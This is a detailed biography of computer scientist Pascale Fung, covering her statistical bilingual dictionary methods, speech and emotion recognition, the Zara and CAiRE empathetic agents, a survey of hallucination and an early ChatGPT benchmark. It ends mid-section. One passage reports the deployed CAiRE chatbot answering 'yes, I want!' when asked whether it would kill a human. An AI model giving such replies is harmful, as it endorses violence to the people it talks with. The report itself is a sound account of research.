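# Pascale Fung: a professional biography, from speech and language research at HKUST to Meta FAIR and AMI Labs

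## Who is Pascale Fung, and what did her early research do?

Pascale Fung (冯雁) is a computer scientist who works on speech, language and dialogue systems. She is co-founder and Chief Research and Innovation Officer of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a company developing world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change. She is also a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Before AMI Labs, she was a senior director of AI research at Meta FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Her research began around 1990 with speech recognition, but she soon moved to the narrower problem of using counts from raw text to build a bilingual dictionary.

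### Education and early posts

Fung earned a BS in electrical engineering from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts in 1988, then an MSc (1993) and a PhD (1997) in computer science from Columbia University. These dates and most of the early ones below come from her HKUST faculty profile, *Pascale Fung*. The year in Paris comes from O'Reilly's speaker biography, *Pascale Fung*, and her recent positions come from her personal web page, *Pascale Fung*.

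- 1988: École Centrale Paris, an engineering school
- 1989–1991: research student in information science, Kyoto University
- 1991: visiting researcher at LIMSI, a laboratory of the French research council CNRS
- 1991–1992: associate scientist, BBN Systems & Technologies, Cambridge, Massachusetts
- 1993–1997: research affiliate, AT&T Bell Laboratories (later AT&T Research)
- from 1997: HKUST
- 2018–2024: director of HKUST's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE)
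- until AMI Labs: senior director of AI research, Meta FAIR
- now: AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun launched shortly after leaving Meta in 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026)

The sources differ slightly on when Fung was at BBN. O'Reilly gives only 1992, but a paper she published in 1991 already places her there, after a stay at LIMSI from April to September.

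In the HKUST interview *Meet Prof Pascale Fung*, she traces her interest in translation to the universal translator in *Star Trek*, which she watched as a schoolgirl in Hong Kong. At that time she also read about Bell Labs in the newspaper *Ming Pao* and decided she wanted to go there. She came to speech recognition later, more or less by accident, in a laboratory at the Paris engineering school, where she read five years' worth of papers and wrote an overview of the field.

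### Speech recognition and statistical translation

Speech recognition turns a sound signal into phonemes, words or sentences. Around 1990, a recogniser trained on one person's voice often failed on another's. In *Improved Speaker Markov Modelling for Unsupervised Speaker Normalization*, Fung, Kawahara and colleagues (1991) give an example with 500 French words and two male speakers. The system recognised more than 90% of each man's words when trained on his own voice, but only 53.6% when trained on the other man's. Their remedy was a statistical map from a new speaker's sounds to those of the speaker the system was trained on. The map was built up while the new speaker used the system, with no special training session. This required lining up two recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds, which they did with dynamic programming, a way of finding the best path through a grid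 of possible matches. Fung used the same technique in her translation work three years later.

At BBN she joined the team behind BYBLOS, a recogniser for spoken questions about air travel. *BBN BYBLOS and HARC February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Results* (Kubala, Barry and colleagues, 1992) reports a word error rate of 6.2% on the 687 questions that a database could answer, significantly better than any other system in the evaluation. BYBLOS relied partly on language models, which are systems trained on text to predict the next piece of text. Its models were tiny by later standards. The team trained them on 14,500 sentences, and they predicted each word from the one or two before it, but they could still favour a likely sentence over an unlikely one that sounded the same.

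Statistical machine translation applies a similar idea to two languages. Researchers have a system estimate which words correspond by using human translations, instead of writing rules. A language model for the target language helps put the output in fluent order. Fung heard about this approach from her thesis advisor at Columbia, when groups at IBM and Bell Labs were pioneering it, and she did part of her thesis work at Bell Labs.

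The data came from parallel corpora, which are collections of texts in one language together with their translations in another. The standard one was the Hansards, the debates of the Canadian Parliament in English and French. A comparable corpus contains texts in two languages on similar subjects that are not translations of each other, such as two newspapers from the same city. In much of her early work, Fung moved from using parallel corpora to using comparable ones.

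### K-vec: a dictionary from positions

Before a system can learn from a parallel corpus, it needs a rough match between the parts of one text and the parts of the other. Existing methods aligned texts using sentence boundaries or similarly spelled words, such as *government* and *gouvernement*. Spelling is little help between English and Chinese, and sentence boundaries often fall in different places. *K-vec* (Fung and Church, 1994), which Fung wrote with Kenneth Church, a researcher at Bell Labs, instead starts by estimating a bilingual dictionary. *Fisheries* and *pêches* cluster in the same stretches of the Canadian parliamentary debates, so a program can identify them as likely translations without any prior information about either language.

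The procedure is short:

1. Cut each text into K equal segments.
2. Give every word a list of K ones and zeros, with a one for each segment in which the word occurs.
3. For an English word and a French word, count the segments that contain both ($a$), only the English word ($b$), only the French word ($c$) and neither ($d$).
4. Compare how often the two words share a segment with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is mutual information, $\log_2 \frac{P(e,f)}{P(e)\,P(f)}$, where $P(e,f)=a/K$, $P(e)=(a+b)/K$ and $P(f)=(a+c)/K$.
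5. Throw out pairs whose score could easily be luck.

In an invented example with K = 10, an English word occurs in segments 1, 2 and 10. A French word in the same segments gives $a=3$, so all three probabilities are 0.3 and the score is $\log_2(0.3/0.09)$, about 1.74. The two words occur together more than three times as often as expected by chance. A French word in segments 1, 5 and 7 shares only segment 1, so the joint probability drops to 0.1 and the score is $\log_2(0.1/0.09)$, about 0.15, which is close to zero.

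The last step matters because mutual information flatters rare words. Two words that occur once each, and happen to fall in the same segment, get a very high score. Fung and Church therefore also computed a t-score,

$$t \approx \frac{P(e,f)-P(e)\,P(f)}{\sqrt{P(e,f)/K}},$$

and kept only pairs with a value of at least 1.65. The perfect match in the example gets 1.21 and fails. In fact no pair can pass with ten segments, however well its words match, because the formula never rises much above 1.2 when K is 10. With 100 segments, three shared segments and no others give 1.68, just enough. Too many segments cause the opposite trouble, since a word and its translation start to land in neighbouring segments and the signal disappears. Fung and Church settled on the square root of the size of the corpus, which would be about 400 for the English side of their Hansard fragment, with its 165,160 words.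 To keep the search manageable they also looked only at words that occurred between three and ten times.

They called the result a "quick-and-dirty" dictionary, which seems fair. Of the 30 best pairs they print, half are names, numbers or other words spelled the same in both languages, though the program did not use spelling. Six more are ordinary translations, like *bois* and *lumber*. Most of the rest pair a word with a neighbour of its translation, such as *Santé* ("health") with *Welfare*, from the name of the health and welfare ministry. They give no overall accuracy figure. The dictionary was a starting point for a finer alignment program, and a few dozen decent pairs may be enough for that.

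### DK-vec: a dictionary from gaps

K-vec did worse on the texts Fung wanted it for, a Japanese–English software manual and the debates of Hong Kong's legislature. In *Aligning Noisy Parallel Corpora Across Language Groups* (1994), Fung and Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia, explain that equal segments correspond only if both texts advance at the same pace. Translations between Asian and European languages tend to be freer, and real documents have gaps. The Japanese manual lacked many picture files that were in the English one, and its programming examples often differed. One missing chunk shifts everything after it, so a word and its translation no longer fall in the same segments.

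Their replacement, DK-vec (the D is for "dynamic"), uses the gaps between a word's occurrences instead of its positions. Suppose a word appears at positions 100, 200 and 1,000, and its translation appears at 400, 505 and 1,320 because someone added a long preface. The positions differ by hundreds of words, but the gaps are nearly the same, at 100 and 800 in one text and 105 and 815 in the other.

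Real words don't line up so neatly. In the Hong Kong debates the English word *Governor* occurred 212 times and its Chinese counterpart 254 times, so one list of gaps was longer than the other. Fung and McKeown compared the lists by dynamic time warping, which speech researchers used to match two utterances spoken at different speeds. The method uses a grid with one list along the bottom and the other up the side. A path starts in the bottom left corner and at each step moves right, up or diagonally, whichever brings together the two gaps closest in size, and the program adds up the differences along the way. A low total means that one list needed little stretching to fit the other, so the two words are a good match. Before this comparison, two quick filters drop any pair whose words first appear more than half a text apart, or where one word is more than twice as frequent as the other.

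On about 700K of the Hong Kong debates, 32 of the 42 pairs with the best (lowest) scores were correct, and the ten errors were words that stood close together in the text. Because only the best-scoring pairs were counted, this result is weak evidence of how accurate a full dictionary would be. A follow-up for nouns and names, *A pattern matching method for finding noun and proper noun translations* (1995), reached 73.1% precision using part-of-speech tags in one language. In *A statistical view on bilingual lexicon extraction*, Fung (1998) reports 55.35% for DK-vec on a small corpus and 89.93% on a larger one. This wide spread is consistent with a method that needs a word to recur many times before the gaps between its occurrences form a recognisable pattern.

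### Doing without translations

These methods still required a translated text, and there were few for Chinese or Japanese paired with English. Without one, a program can't match words by their positions and the gaps between them, because two newspapers don't mention things in the same order. Fung's first attempt at a substitute, *Compiling Bilingual Lexicon Entries From a Non-Parallel English-Chinese Corpus* (1995), compared how varied each word's surroundings are, on the theory that a word with varied contexts has a translation with varied contexts. This is a weak clue because many words have about equally varied contexts.

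A better clue was which other words a word tends to appear with. The German researcher Reinhard Rapp had argued in 1995 that patterns of co-occurrence carry over between languages, but his method required too much computation to use at any scale. Fung and McKeown (1997), in *Finding Terminology Translations from Non-parallel Corpora*, made the idea practical with a seed dictionary, a list of word pairs whose translation is already known. They represented an unknown English word as a row of numbers, each measuring how strongly the word was associated with one English seed word. They did the same for an unknown Japanese word, using the Japanese halves of the same pairs. Numbers in the same position in both rows then refer to the same concept, so a program can compare the rows directly. They called this representation the Word Relation Matrix. The seed words, 1,416 for Japanese, had few possible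 translations and were of medium frequency, because very common words are associated with almost everything.

They began with an easy test on two different stretches of the *Wall Street Journal*, where the right "translation" of each English word is the word itself. The top candidate was correct for 29% of 582 words. The hard test matched Japanese terms from the *Nikkei* financial newspaper to English terms in the *Journal*.

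| English candidates | Top candidate correct |
|---|---|
| the 19 right answers only | 10 of 19 |
| those plus 293 other terms | 4 of 19 |
| those plus 383 single words | 6 of 19 |

The paper summarizes the program's accuracy as around 30%. That figure is based on very few terms, but a random guess among 312 candidates would almost never be right, so the signal was real. The correct answer was also often among the top 20, which suggested the program could help translators. Three Chinese speakers who could read most of the Japanese terms translated an average of 8 of the 19 unaided, and between 17 and 18 with the program's lists. They worked on the same 19 terms each time, so some of the gain may have come from seeing them twice.

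The following year Fung, by then at HKUST, faced a more urgent translation problem. During a bird flu scare, the word *liougan* (flu) had suddenly become common in Hong Kong newspapers. An English–Chinese translation system with a 20,000-entry lexicon could not translate it, and no translated texts contained it yet. In *An IR Approach for Translating New Words from Nonparallel, Comparable Texts*, Fung and Yee (1998) downloaded the *Hong Kong Standard* and *Ming Pao* for 12 to 31 December 1997 and searched them for a translation.

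They described each word by a context vector, a list of how often each word in the system's lexicon occurred in the same sentences. The lexicon also served as the seed dictionary linking the two languages. *Liougan* and *flu* shared 233 context words, while *liougan* and *Africa* shared 121. Raw counts were not enough, because *Hong Kong* appeared near so many different words. So they used a standard technique from document search, multiplying each count by a weight that shrinks as the context word becomes more common overall, $\log(n_{\max}/n_i)+1$, where $n_i$ is the word's frequency and $n_{\max}$ that of the most frequent word. On the English side, *virus* got a weight of 1.81 and *Hong Kong* 1.23.

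The basic similarity measure was the cosine of the two vectors,

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2 \,\sum_i e_i^2}},$$

where $c_i$ and $e_i$ are the Chinese and English values for seed pair $i$. It is high when both words are strong on the same seeds. With unweighted counts it put the surname *Lei* ahead of *flu*. One of the two versions that worked best multiplied this cosine by a related measure, which used the weighted counts and also discounted doubtful dictionary entries: if an English word was only the third translation listed for a Chinese one, that pair counted for a third. *Flu* then came first with a score of 0.0077, and *poultry* was a distant second at 0.0020.

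Beyond the flu example, the results are limited. Fung and Yee list 31 Chinese words that were missing from the lexicon, set aside those that were too rare or too ambiguous, and compared the rest with 118 English candidates. The correct translation ranked first for six words. They describe precision as good and recall as low. The method wrongly offered *Tung* as a match for *Chee-hwa*, another part of the name of Hong Kong's chief executive, and *poultry* as a match for *flu*. Words that appear in the same news stories occur near similar words whether or not they mean the same thing, and no choice of similarity formula fully removes that problem.

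### What later work kept and what it replaced

Researchers now call the task bilingual lexicon induction. *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020) credits Rapp and Fung, among others, with extending it from parallel texts to unrelated ones. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) describes the use of a seed dictionary to link context counts across languages as an important predecessor of later methods. The Association for Computational Linguistics also cited her work on comparable corpora when it made her a fellow.

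Later researchers kept the assumption that a word and its translation appear in similar contexts, and for a long time they also kept the seed dictionary. From about 2013 they replaced the count vectors with word embeddings, much shorter lists of numbers that a program learns from text. Every number in Fung's vectors belongs to a known pair of words, so two languages are comparable from the start. The numbers in an embedding have no such labels, so researchers used the dictionary as a source of examples, often several thousand, for fitting a linear map that carries a word's vector in one language close to its translation's vector in the other. Later versions needed less, for instance only the numerals or identical strings that two languages share, and tools such as MUSE and VecMap can run without a seed dictionary.

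The newer methods haven't beaten the old ones at everything. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) treats MUSE, which is also the field's usual benchmark, as the modern update of the early lexicon work. But it notes that many of MUSE's test pairs are the same word in both languages, and that gaps may make MUSE worse than older methods at distinguishing a word's senses. Specialist vocabulary, Fung's original target, is still a research problem. *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models* (2025) addresses English and Chinese terms in medicine, law and finance.

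Much of the recent interest in lexicon induction is in using it as a tool for other tasks rather than to make dictionaries. *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (2025) examines it as a test of how well two embedding spaces line up. The paper finds that combining the older mapping techniques with multilingual models usually works best, though multilingual models alone sometimes do better for languages with little data. *TokAlign++* (2026) treats the token vocabularies of two language models (the word fragments they read and write) as two languages, and uses lexicon induction to match fragments between them.

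## What did she work on at HKUST before 2018, and what were her fellowships for?

Fung first came to HKUST as a visitor in 1994, when the university was new. She recalls in HKUST's *Women in Engineering* interview that she decided it would be "more fun" to work there than to stay at Bell Labs. She joined when she finished her PhD in 1997, and her paper with McKeown from that year lists HKUST's electrical engineering department as her address. She later became a chair professor, a rank above professor. The date of that promotion is unclear, but it was probably 2018 or later, since a speaker biography for Privacy Conference 2018 lists her as Professor.

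Fung co-founded the Human Language Technology Center (HLTC) at HKUST. A biography on the CogX conference site says that her colleague Dekai Wu founded it, but HKUST's *About HLTC* names a core group of seven from electrical engineering and computer science, including Fung and Wu. The group wanted to make speech technology for Chinese as good as that for European languages. Their hardest goal was to translate a phone call from a busy street corner in Hong Kong, so that one person could ask "which p- place didja wanna meet at?" and the other would hear it in Chinese.

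Fung also directed InterACT at HKUST, which O'Reilly's biography of her describes as a joint centre with Carnegie Mellon, Karlsruhe and Waseda universities. In 2011 she founded the university's Women Faculty Association and became its first chair. She had spent more than twenty years working mostly with men, and saw few women on the faculty who could be role models for engineering students.

### Accented and mixed speech

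A standard speech recogniser searches for the word sequence $W$ that maximises

$$P(A\mid W)\,P(W),$$

where $A$ is the audio. An acoustic model supplies the first factor, the probability that those words would produce this sound, and a language model supplies the second.

Accents make the first factor less reliable. If the acoustic model was trained on American speakers, a word in a Hong Kong accent may match the model of some other word better than its own. Mandarin has the same problem, because the speech databases contained standard Mandarin and many people speak it with a regional accent. Most systems used a separate training set for each accent, which takes a lot of human effort to collect. The HLTC group planned to adapt an existing model instead. They reasoned that an accent has a single cause, the speaker's native language, so they could treat it separately from differences in age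 or sex. They could either modify the model using rules about how speakers of that language form sounds or adjust its statistical parameters to fit the accent. This was a research plan and included no error rates.

Speech that mixes languages causes problems for both factors. Many people in Hong Kong use English words in Cantonese sentences, so a recogniser with separate models for each language would have to switch models mid-sentence. A language model trained on only one language assigns almost no probability to words from the other.

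Fung and her co-author Li worked on the language model for mixed Chinese and English. *The Decades Progress on Code-Switching Research in NLP* (2022) describes how, in 2012 and 2013, they built in a rule from linguistics called the equivalence constraint, under which people change language only where the grammar of both languages allows it. For example, Chinese and English both put the object after the verb, so a speaker can switch between the verb and the object. But English puts "on the table" after "the book" and Chinese puts it before, so the rule forbids a switch there. In 2014 they used a different rule, which forbids a switch between a grammatical word such as "that" and the phrase it introduces. They first used a translation model to add mixed-language word sequences to the recogniser's search, then used a parser to remove those that broke the rule. This leaves the recogniser fewer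 implausible sentences to choose from, but it can also remove the right one if the speaker broke the rule.

In *Towards End-to-end Automatic Code-Switching Speech Recognition* (2018), Winata, Madotto, Fung and colleagues trained a neural network on English and Mandarin recordings, then fine-tuned it on speech that mixed the two languages. One difficulty was that some English and Mandarin words sound alike, such as *one* and *wàn* ("ten thousand"). The researchers report a 5% improvement in the character error rate.

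### Zara and the measurement of emotion

Fung became interested in emotion around 2009, when her group built a Chinese phone assistant. In *How to Build an Empathetic Robot*, her 2015 article for *Scientific American*, she recalls that people naturally reacted to such assistants emotionally and got frustrated when the machine misunderstood them. She proposed adding an "empathy module", software that estimates a person's emotion from their face, voice and words and directs the machine's response.

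Her group first studied stress in speech. They asked HKUST students 12 increasingly stressful questions and collected about 10 hours of speech in English, Mandarin and Cantonese. Their program recognised stress correctly 70% of the time, which Fung describes as close to human listeners' accuracy.

In 2015 the lab combined its speech and emotion programs into Zara the Supergirl, a cartoon character on a screen. Zara guessed the user's gender and ethnicity from a webcam picture, asked about things like childhood memories and their last vacation, and after about five minutes guessed the user's personality type. The group showed it at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that September.

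Fung, Dey and colleagues (2016) describe the first version in *Zara The Supergirl*. The program learned tone of voice from recordings of seven actors reading dates and numbers with different emotions, so the words themselves did not reveal the emotion. It judged what the user said by counting positive and negative words from a dictionary and adjusting for negation, so "I am not at all happy" came out negative.

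The voice part was too slow. It relied on hundreds of hand-designed measurements of the sound, and methods of this kind typically took a few dozen seconds per utterance. Bertero, Siddique and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Speech Emotion and Sentiment Recognition for Interactive Dialogue Systems*, replaced these measurements with a convolutional neural network, which learns for itself what to measure:

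1. Reduce the recording to 8,000 samples per second.
2. Slide a window of 200 samples (25 milliseconds) along it in steps of 50, and calculate a list of numbers from each window, using the same learned weights every time.
3. For each position in the list, keep only the largest value from the whole clip. This gives a summary of the same length for any clip.
4. Use further layers to turn the summary into a probability that the clip expresses a given emotion.

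They trained the network on TED talks cut into clips of about 13 seconds and compared it with a standard classifier that used the hand-designed measurements.

| Emotion | Older method, % correct | Network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 55.0 | 61.2 |
| Anxiety | 56.3 | 62.0 |
| Anger | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Loneliness | 61.1 | 66.6 |
| Happiness | 50.9 | 60.1 |
| Sadness | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| Average | 61.2 | 65.7 |

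Each row is a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether a clip is angry. If half the clips were angry, guessing would get 50%, so an average of 65.7% is modest. The labels are also doubtful, because a commercial program produced them and Bertero and colleagues suspect that errors remained after people corrected them. TED speakers are performing for an audience, so the results may not carry over to someone chatting with a cartoon character.

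The gain in speed was more impressive. The network took 162 milliseconds per clip on an ordinary laptop. A larger version did better in early tests but took about six seconds. *Zara* (Fung, Dey and colleagues, 2016) gives the smaller network's time as 1.62 milliseconds. This is probably a slip, since Bertero and colleagues also report 13 milliseconds per second of speech, which fits the 162 millisecond figure.

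A second network, trained on 1.6 million tweets, classified the user's words as positive or negative. On 821 short utterances from conversations with a machine, its F-score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 82.5, compared with 77.7 for counting keywords. But its accuracy was slightly lower, 72.2% compared with 73.5%, so counting keywords worked about as well on the kind of data Zara handles.

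Zara used both estimates to choose each reply. If a user said they had lost their luggage on a bad vacation, it said it hoped the next one would be better. If the vacation had been amazing, it replied, "That sounds great. I would like to travel with you." About a quarter of the 184 user responses the group recorded in late 2015 were challenges, most often attempts to avoid the topic. If a user was repeatedly abusive, Zara said it was concerned about their stress and then asked for an apology.

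The group also tried to detect humour in sitcoms, counting a line as a punchline if canned laughter followed within a second. In *Towards Empathetic Human-Robot Interactions* (Fung, Bertero and colleagues, 2016), their network got an F-score of 70.3 on *The Big Bang Theory*, against 66.5 for an older method. When they trained it on that show and *Seinfeld* and tested it on *Friends*, it got only 32.9, while the older method got 51.7. Much of what the network had learned was apparently specific to the shows it was trained on.

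In *Zara Returns*, Siddique, Kampman and colleagues (2017) tested a gentle, a tough and a robotic virtual agent on 36 participants. About 78% preferred the gentle agent, 17% the tough one and 5% the robotic one. They took this as support for agents that adapt to each user's personality, but the evidence for that is weak, and the simpler reading is that most people prefer a gentle agent. Kampman, Siddique and colleagues (2017) describe the same study in more detail in *Adapting a Virtual Agent to User Personality*. Participants watched videos of three agents with fixed personalities, none of which adapted to the user. Openness, the personality trait most closely related to people's preferences, explained only about 8% of the variation, which could be chance with 36 people.

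Another study of Zara, *Perceived Emotional Intelligence in Virtual Agents* (2017), found that users thought an agent that expressed emotion was more emotionally intelligent than one that did not, but that simple expressions might not be enough.

Fung's group called Zara the first prototype of a spoken-language system with a full empathy module. Machines had responded to emotion before Zara. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) describes the earlier robot Kismet, which had no language but responded with posture, tone of voice and facial expression. It also describes iCat, whose users preferred it when it showed empathy.

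### The case for empathetic machines

Fung wanted machines to be companions as well as assistants. In her *Scientific American* article, she imagines them caring for the elderly and teaching children, and argues that making them more human is more important than making them perfectly accurate.

Earlier that year, her World Economic Forum article *Can we ever build a robot with empathy?* (2015) responded to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI could threaten humanity. She accepted that machines can cause accidents and need safety checks, but thought they would be malicious only if people built them that way. She wrote that programmers would determine whether machines used their knowledge of emotions for or against us. That answer is less reassuring for machines that learn their behaviour from examples. In a 2016 article on the London School of Economics' business blog, she wrote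 that people would have to teach robots values, and that the next challenge was getting machines to learn values automatically.

In the 2016 article, Fung also responds to readers of the *Scientific American* piece. One had objected that emotions are what make us human, and that robots shouldn't have them or take over caregiving jobs. Fung replied that people had learned new skills in earlier industrial revolutions, and that a home-care robot needs to understand a baby's cry or a patient's groan. She also thought people would not trust a robot that walks and carries weights unless they had "mutual empathy" with it.

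A harder objection is that a machine can imitate empathy without feeling anything. McDonald (2015), in *Truly empathic robots will be a long time coming*, asked whether AI could ever respond genuinely to human experience. The version on the World Economic Forum's site, *Will robots ever have empathy?* (2015), concludes that we are still far from simulating human empathy, but that "near enough" might do for everyday use.

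Fung's position is close to that. She wrote that Zara replies "in ways that mimic empathy", and that AI researchers cannot say what makes humans sentient. Her argument is mainly about usefulness, and a machine that notices distress could be useful without feeling any. But her group defines empathy as recognising and *sharing* another's emotion. Zara recognised emotions with modest accuracy, and there is no evidence that it shared them. The objection therefore counts against calling Zara empathetic more than against building it. Showing that such machines are useful would require evidence that they help patients or children, and the 2017 studies measured only what people thought of the agent.

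Zara's proposed use in first job interviews looks especially doubtful. HKUST's research magazine suggested that Zara could conduct them without unconscious bias, but the 2017 model that judged personality from voice learned from crowd workers' impressions of video bloggers, so it could reproduce the workers' biases. It was also right only 62% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The magazine article also says Fung believed laws would be needed to prevent abuse of AI.

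### Commercial products

Popular accounts of Fung's career credit her group with three firsts: a Chinese natural-language search engine in 2001, a Chinese phone assistant in 2010 and an emotion-aware speaker in 2017. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from Fung herself. In the HKUST interview, she attributes the search engine to start-ups from the HLTC, not to her own group, and calls it the world's first. She describes the phone assistant as "the first Chinese equivalent of Siri".

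The Moodbox speaker came out of Fung's research on music. Her group collected 5,000 pieces, and musicologists had sorted a few hundred of them into 14 moods. The group trained a program to recognise these moods from the sound. Fung and some former students then started Ivo Technologies to build Moodbox, which would control music and lighting in the home and respond to the user's emotions. In late 2015 it was still a planned product. By 2017 her papers listed a company called EMOS Technologies as her second affiliation.

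### Fellowships and professional posts

Four professional societies have made Fung a fellow.

| Year | Society | Field | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | engineering and computing | "contributions to human-machine interactions" |
| 2015 | International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) | speech science and technology | contributions to spoken interaction between humans and machines |
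| 2020 | Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | language processing | statistical methods, comparable corpora, and systems that "understand and empathize with humans" |
| 2022 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | artificial intelligence | conversational AI, and ethical AI "principles and algorithms" |

HKUST announced her IEEE fellowship for 2015, the year the lab began assembling Zara, so it probably honours her earlier work on speech. The ACL fellowship covers the longest period, from her dictionary research in the 1990s to Zara and the empathetic chatbots from 2019 onward. The AAAI fellowship, which HKUST's *Electronic and Computer Engineering* news page dates to February 2022, is the only one whose citation mentions ethics.

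She has also helped run the field's conferences and journals. She chaired EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in 1999, and her HKUST department profile lists her as program chair of the ACL's 2013 annual meeting. According to her HKUST home page, she was president of SIGDAT, the ACL's group for data-based methods, and an editor of *Computer Speech and Language* from 2015 to 2018. The page also lists her as a founding co-editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's peer-review system, from 2020 to 2022. She served on the board of governors of the IEEE Signal Processing Society.

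## What did the Centre for AI Research do under her direction?

HKUST launched the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) in September 2018, with Fung as founding director. HKUST (2018) called it the first centre at a Hong Kong university to study every side of AI, including its effects on business, education and society. At the launch ceremony, Fung said the consequences would be "dire" if researchers did not start to develop AI for people's benefit. Fung gives the dates of her directorship as 2018 to 2024, but CAiRE's *Leadership* page and the speaker list of ICML (2026), a machine learning conference, still list her as director.

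The centre drew on all four of HKUST's schools. CAiRE's *Introduction* lists what each would teach:

- Engineering: speech and language, computer vision, machine learning, data analysis
- Science: statistics and the mathematics of deep learning
- Business and Management: financial technology, risk, and the effect of AI on jobs
- Humanities and Social Science: ethics, social impact, comparative philosophy

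The centre also planned ethics courses for engineering students and research on how to measure the safety and benefits of AI. Fung's papers at CAiRE were mainly about language technology, so they are poor evidence of how far the other schools took part.

### An empathetic chatbot

Zara, the group's earlier cartoon character, used separate programs to judge emotion and choose a reply. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *CAiRE*, describe a text chatbot, named after the centre, in which a single neural network does both. They trained it in three steps:

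1. They started with GPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books.
2. They trained it on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing characters, to make it better at small talk.
3. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, each with one of 32 labels, such as "joyful".

In the last step, the network received a short description of its own character (one line was "i am a good friend of humans"), the conversation so far and a possible reply. The training objective was to make this sum as small as possible:

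$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_L + \mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_E$$

Each term penalizes one kind of mistake. $\mathcal{L}_L$ is high when the network assigns low probability to the words of the human reply, $\mathcal{L}_S$ when it fails to distinguish that reply from one taken from another conversation, and $\mathcal{L}_E$ when it misclassifies the speaker's emotion. $\alpha$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_L$ relative to the other two terms.

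All three penalties are cross-entropies, which depend on the probability the network assigned to the right answer. If it assigned the correct emotion a probability of 0.5, the penalty is $-\ln 0.5$, about 0.69. At 0.1, it rises to 2.3. Because the same network does all three tasks, what it learns about emotions can also affect how it writes.

The chatbot identified the right emotion 51.6% of the time, while random guessing among 32 labels would be right about 3% of the time. It also predicted the human replies better than earlier systems. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 13.32, compared with 19.05 for the best earlier system. But Lin and colleagues did not report human ratings of its replies, and better prediction of a listener's words does not show that a chatbot is empathetic. They also did not test the network without the emotion penalty. In the older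 comparison systems, adding an emotion task had worsened perplexity from 21.24 to 24.07, so the stronger language model they started from may explain most of the improvement.

They put the chatbot online after a keynote at the 2019 ACL meeting, and more than 500 people used it within a week. Some reported unethical replies. For example, when asked whether it would kill a human, the chatbot might answer "yes, I want!" Fung had written in 2015 that machines would be malicious only if people built them that way. Nobody had intended this answer, but the training data contained no examples of what not to say. The group let users write better replies and trained the chatbot on those. Lin and colleagues write that this greatly reduced the problem, but they give no figures.

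Other researchers soon tried to model why a person feels an emotion as well as which emotion it is. *CARE* (2022) gives the example of a user who was nervous at the gym and decided to concentrate on the music. MoEL, another 2019 system from Fung's group, answered "That is great. I am sure you will do great!" The newer system called the music a good idea, which responded to what the user had said.

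### Hallucination

Hallucination was already a problem for programs that summarise and translate before ChatGPT made the word familiar. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which lists Fung as the last of eleven authors, brings together research on the problem from across the field. It defines hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and divides it into two types.

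An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same article says that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started but doesn't say where, and a summary adds that China has started them.

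The statement about China could well be true. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with real-world facts. An extra fact may make a chatbot more interesting, but it could be dangerous in a summary of a patient's records.

Some of the causes are in the training data. Researchers built a collection called WIKIBIO by pairing the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages with the first sentences of the articles. About 62% of those sentences contained information missing from the box, so a model trained on the pairs learns to add facts. Other causes arise during training or text generation, and the survey describes remedies for both kinds.

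| Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Training examples contain facts missing from the source | Rewrite the examples by hand, or filter out the bad ones |
| The model misreads the source or mixes up similar names | Add retrieved facts to the input, or change how the model processes it |
| The program picks words partly at random, for variety | Reduce the randomness as the sentence goes on |
| The model learns from correct text but has to continue its own, so errors build up | Use reinforcement learning to reward output that agrees with the source |

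A large model may also rely more on what it memorised in training than on the text it is given. The remedies have drawbacks, since restricting a program's choice of words to keep it faithful to the source may make its writing less fluent or less varied.

Hallucination was also hard to measure. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 25% of summaries from the best systems contained hallucinations, which the usual scores for word overlap did not reliably detect. One alternative was to have one program write questions about the summary and another answer them from the source, then check whether the answers matched the summary, but both programs could make mistakes.

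The survey's definition fits summaries and translations best because they can be checked against a source, which a chatbot answering from memory often lacks. Later reviews focus on large language models, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites several, including a new taxonomy from the same year. The older distinction is still useful when a chatbot answers from documents it has retrieved. Fung later argued that world models are needed to address hallucination.

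### Testing ChatGPT in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT without publishing benchmark results. In February 2023, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published what they believed was the first outside benchmark of it, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*. They tested the version of 15 December 2022 on 23 datasets covering eight kinds of language task. Because ChatGPT had no programming interface yet, they used the public website and only 30 to 200 examples per task.

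On 9 of the 13 datasets with a suitable comparison, ChatGPT beat the best earlier language models not trained for the task. It beat specially trained models on only four. On reasoning questions, it got 26 of 30 about time right, but only 8 of 30 that required combining facts from several documents. On one test of inductive reasoning, it scored 0 out of 30 with a plain prompt and 20 when the researchers explicitly asked for a reasonable inference. With so few questions, a score of 20 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

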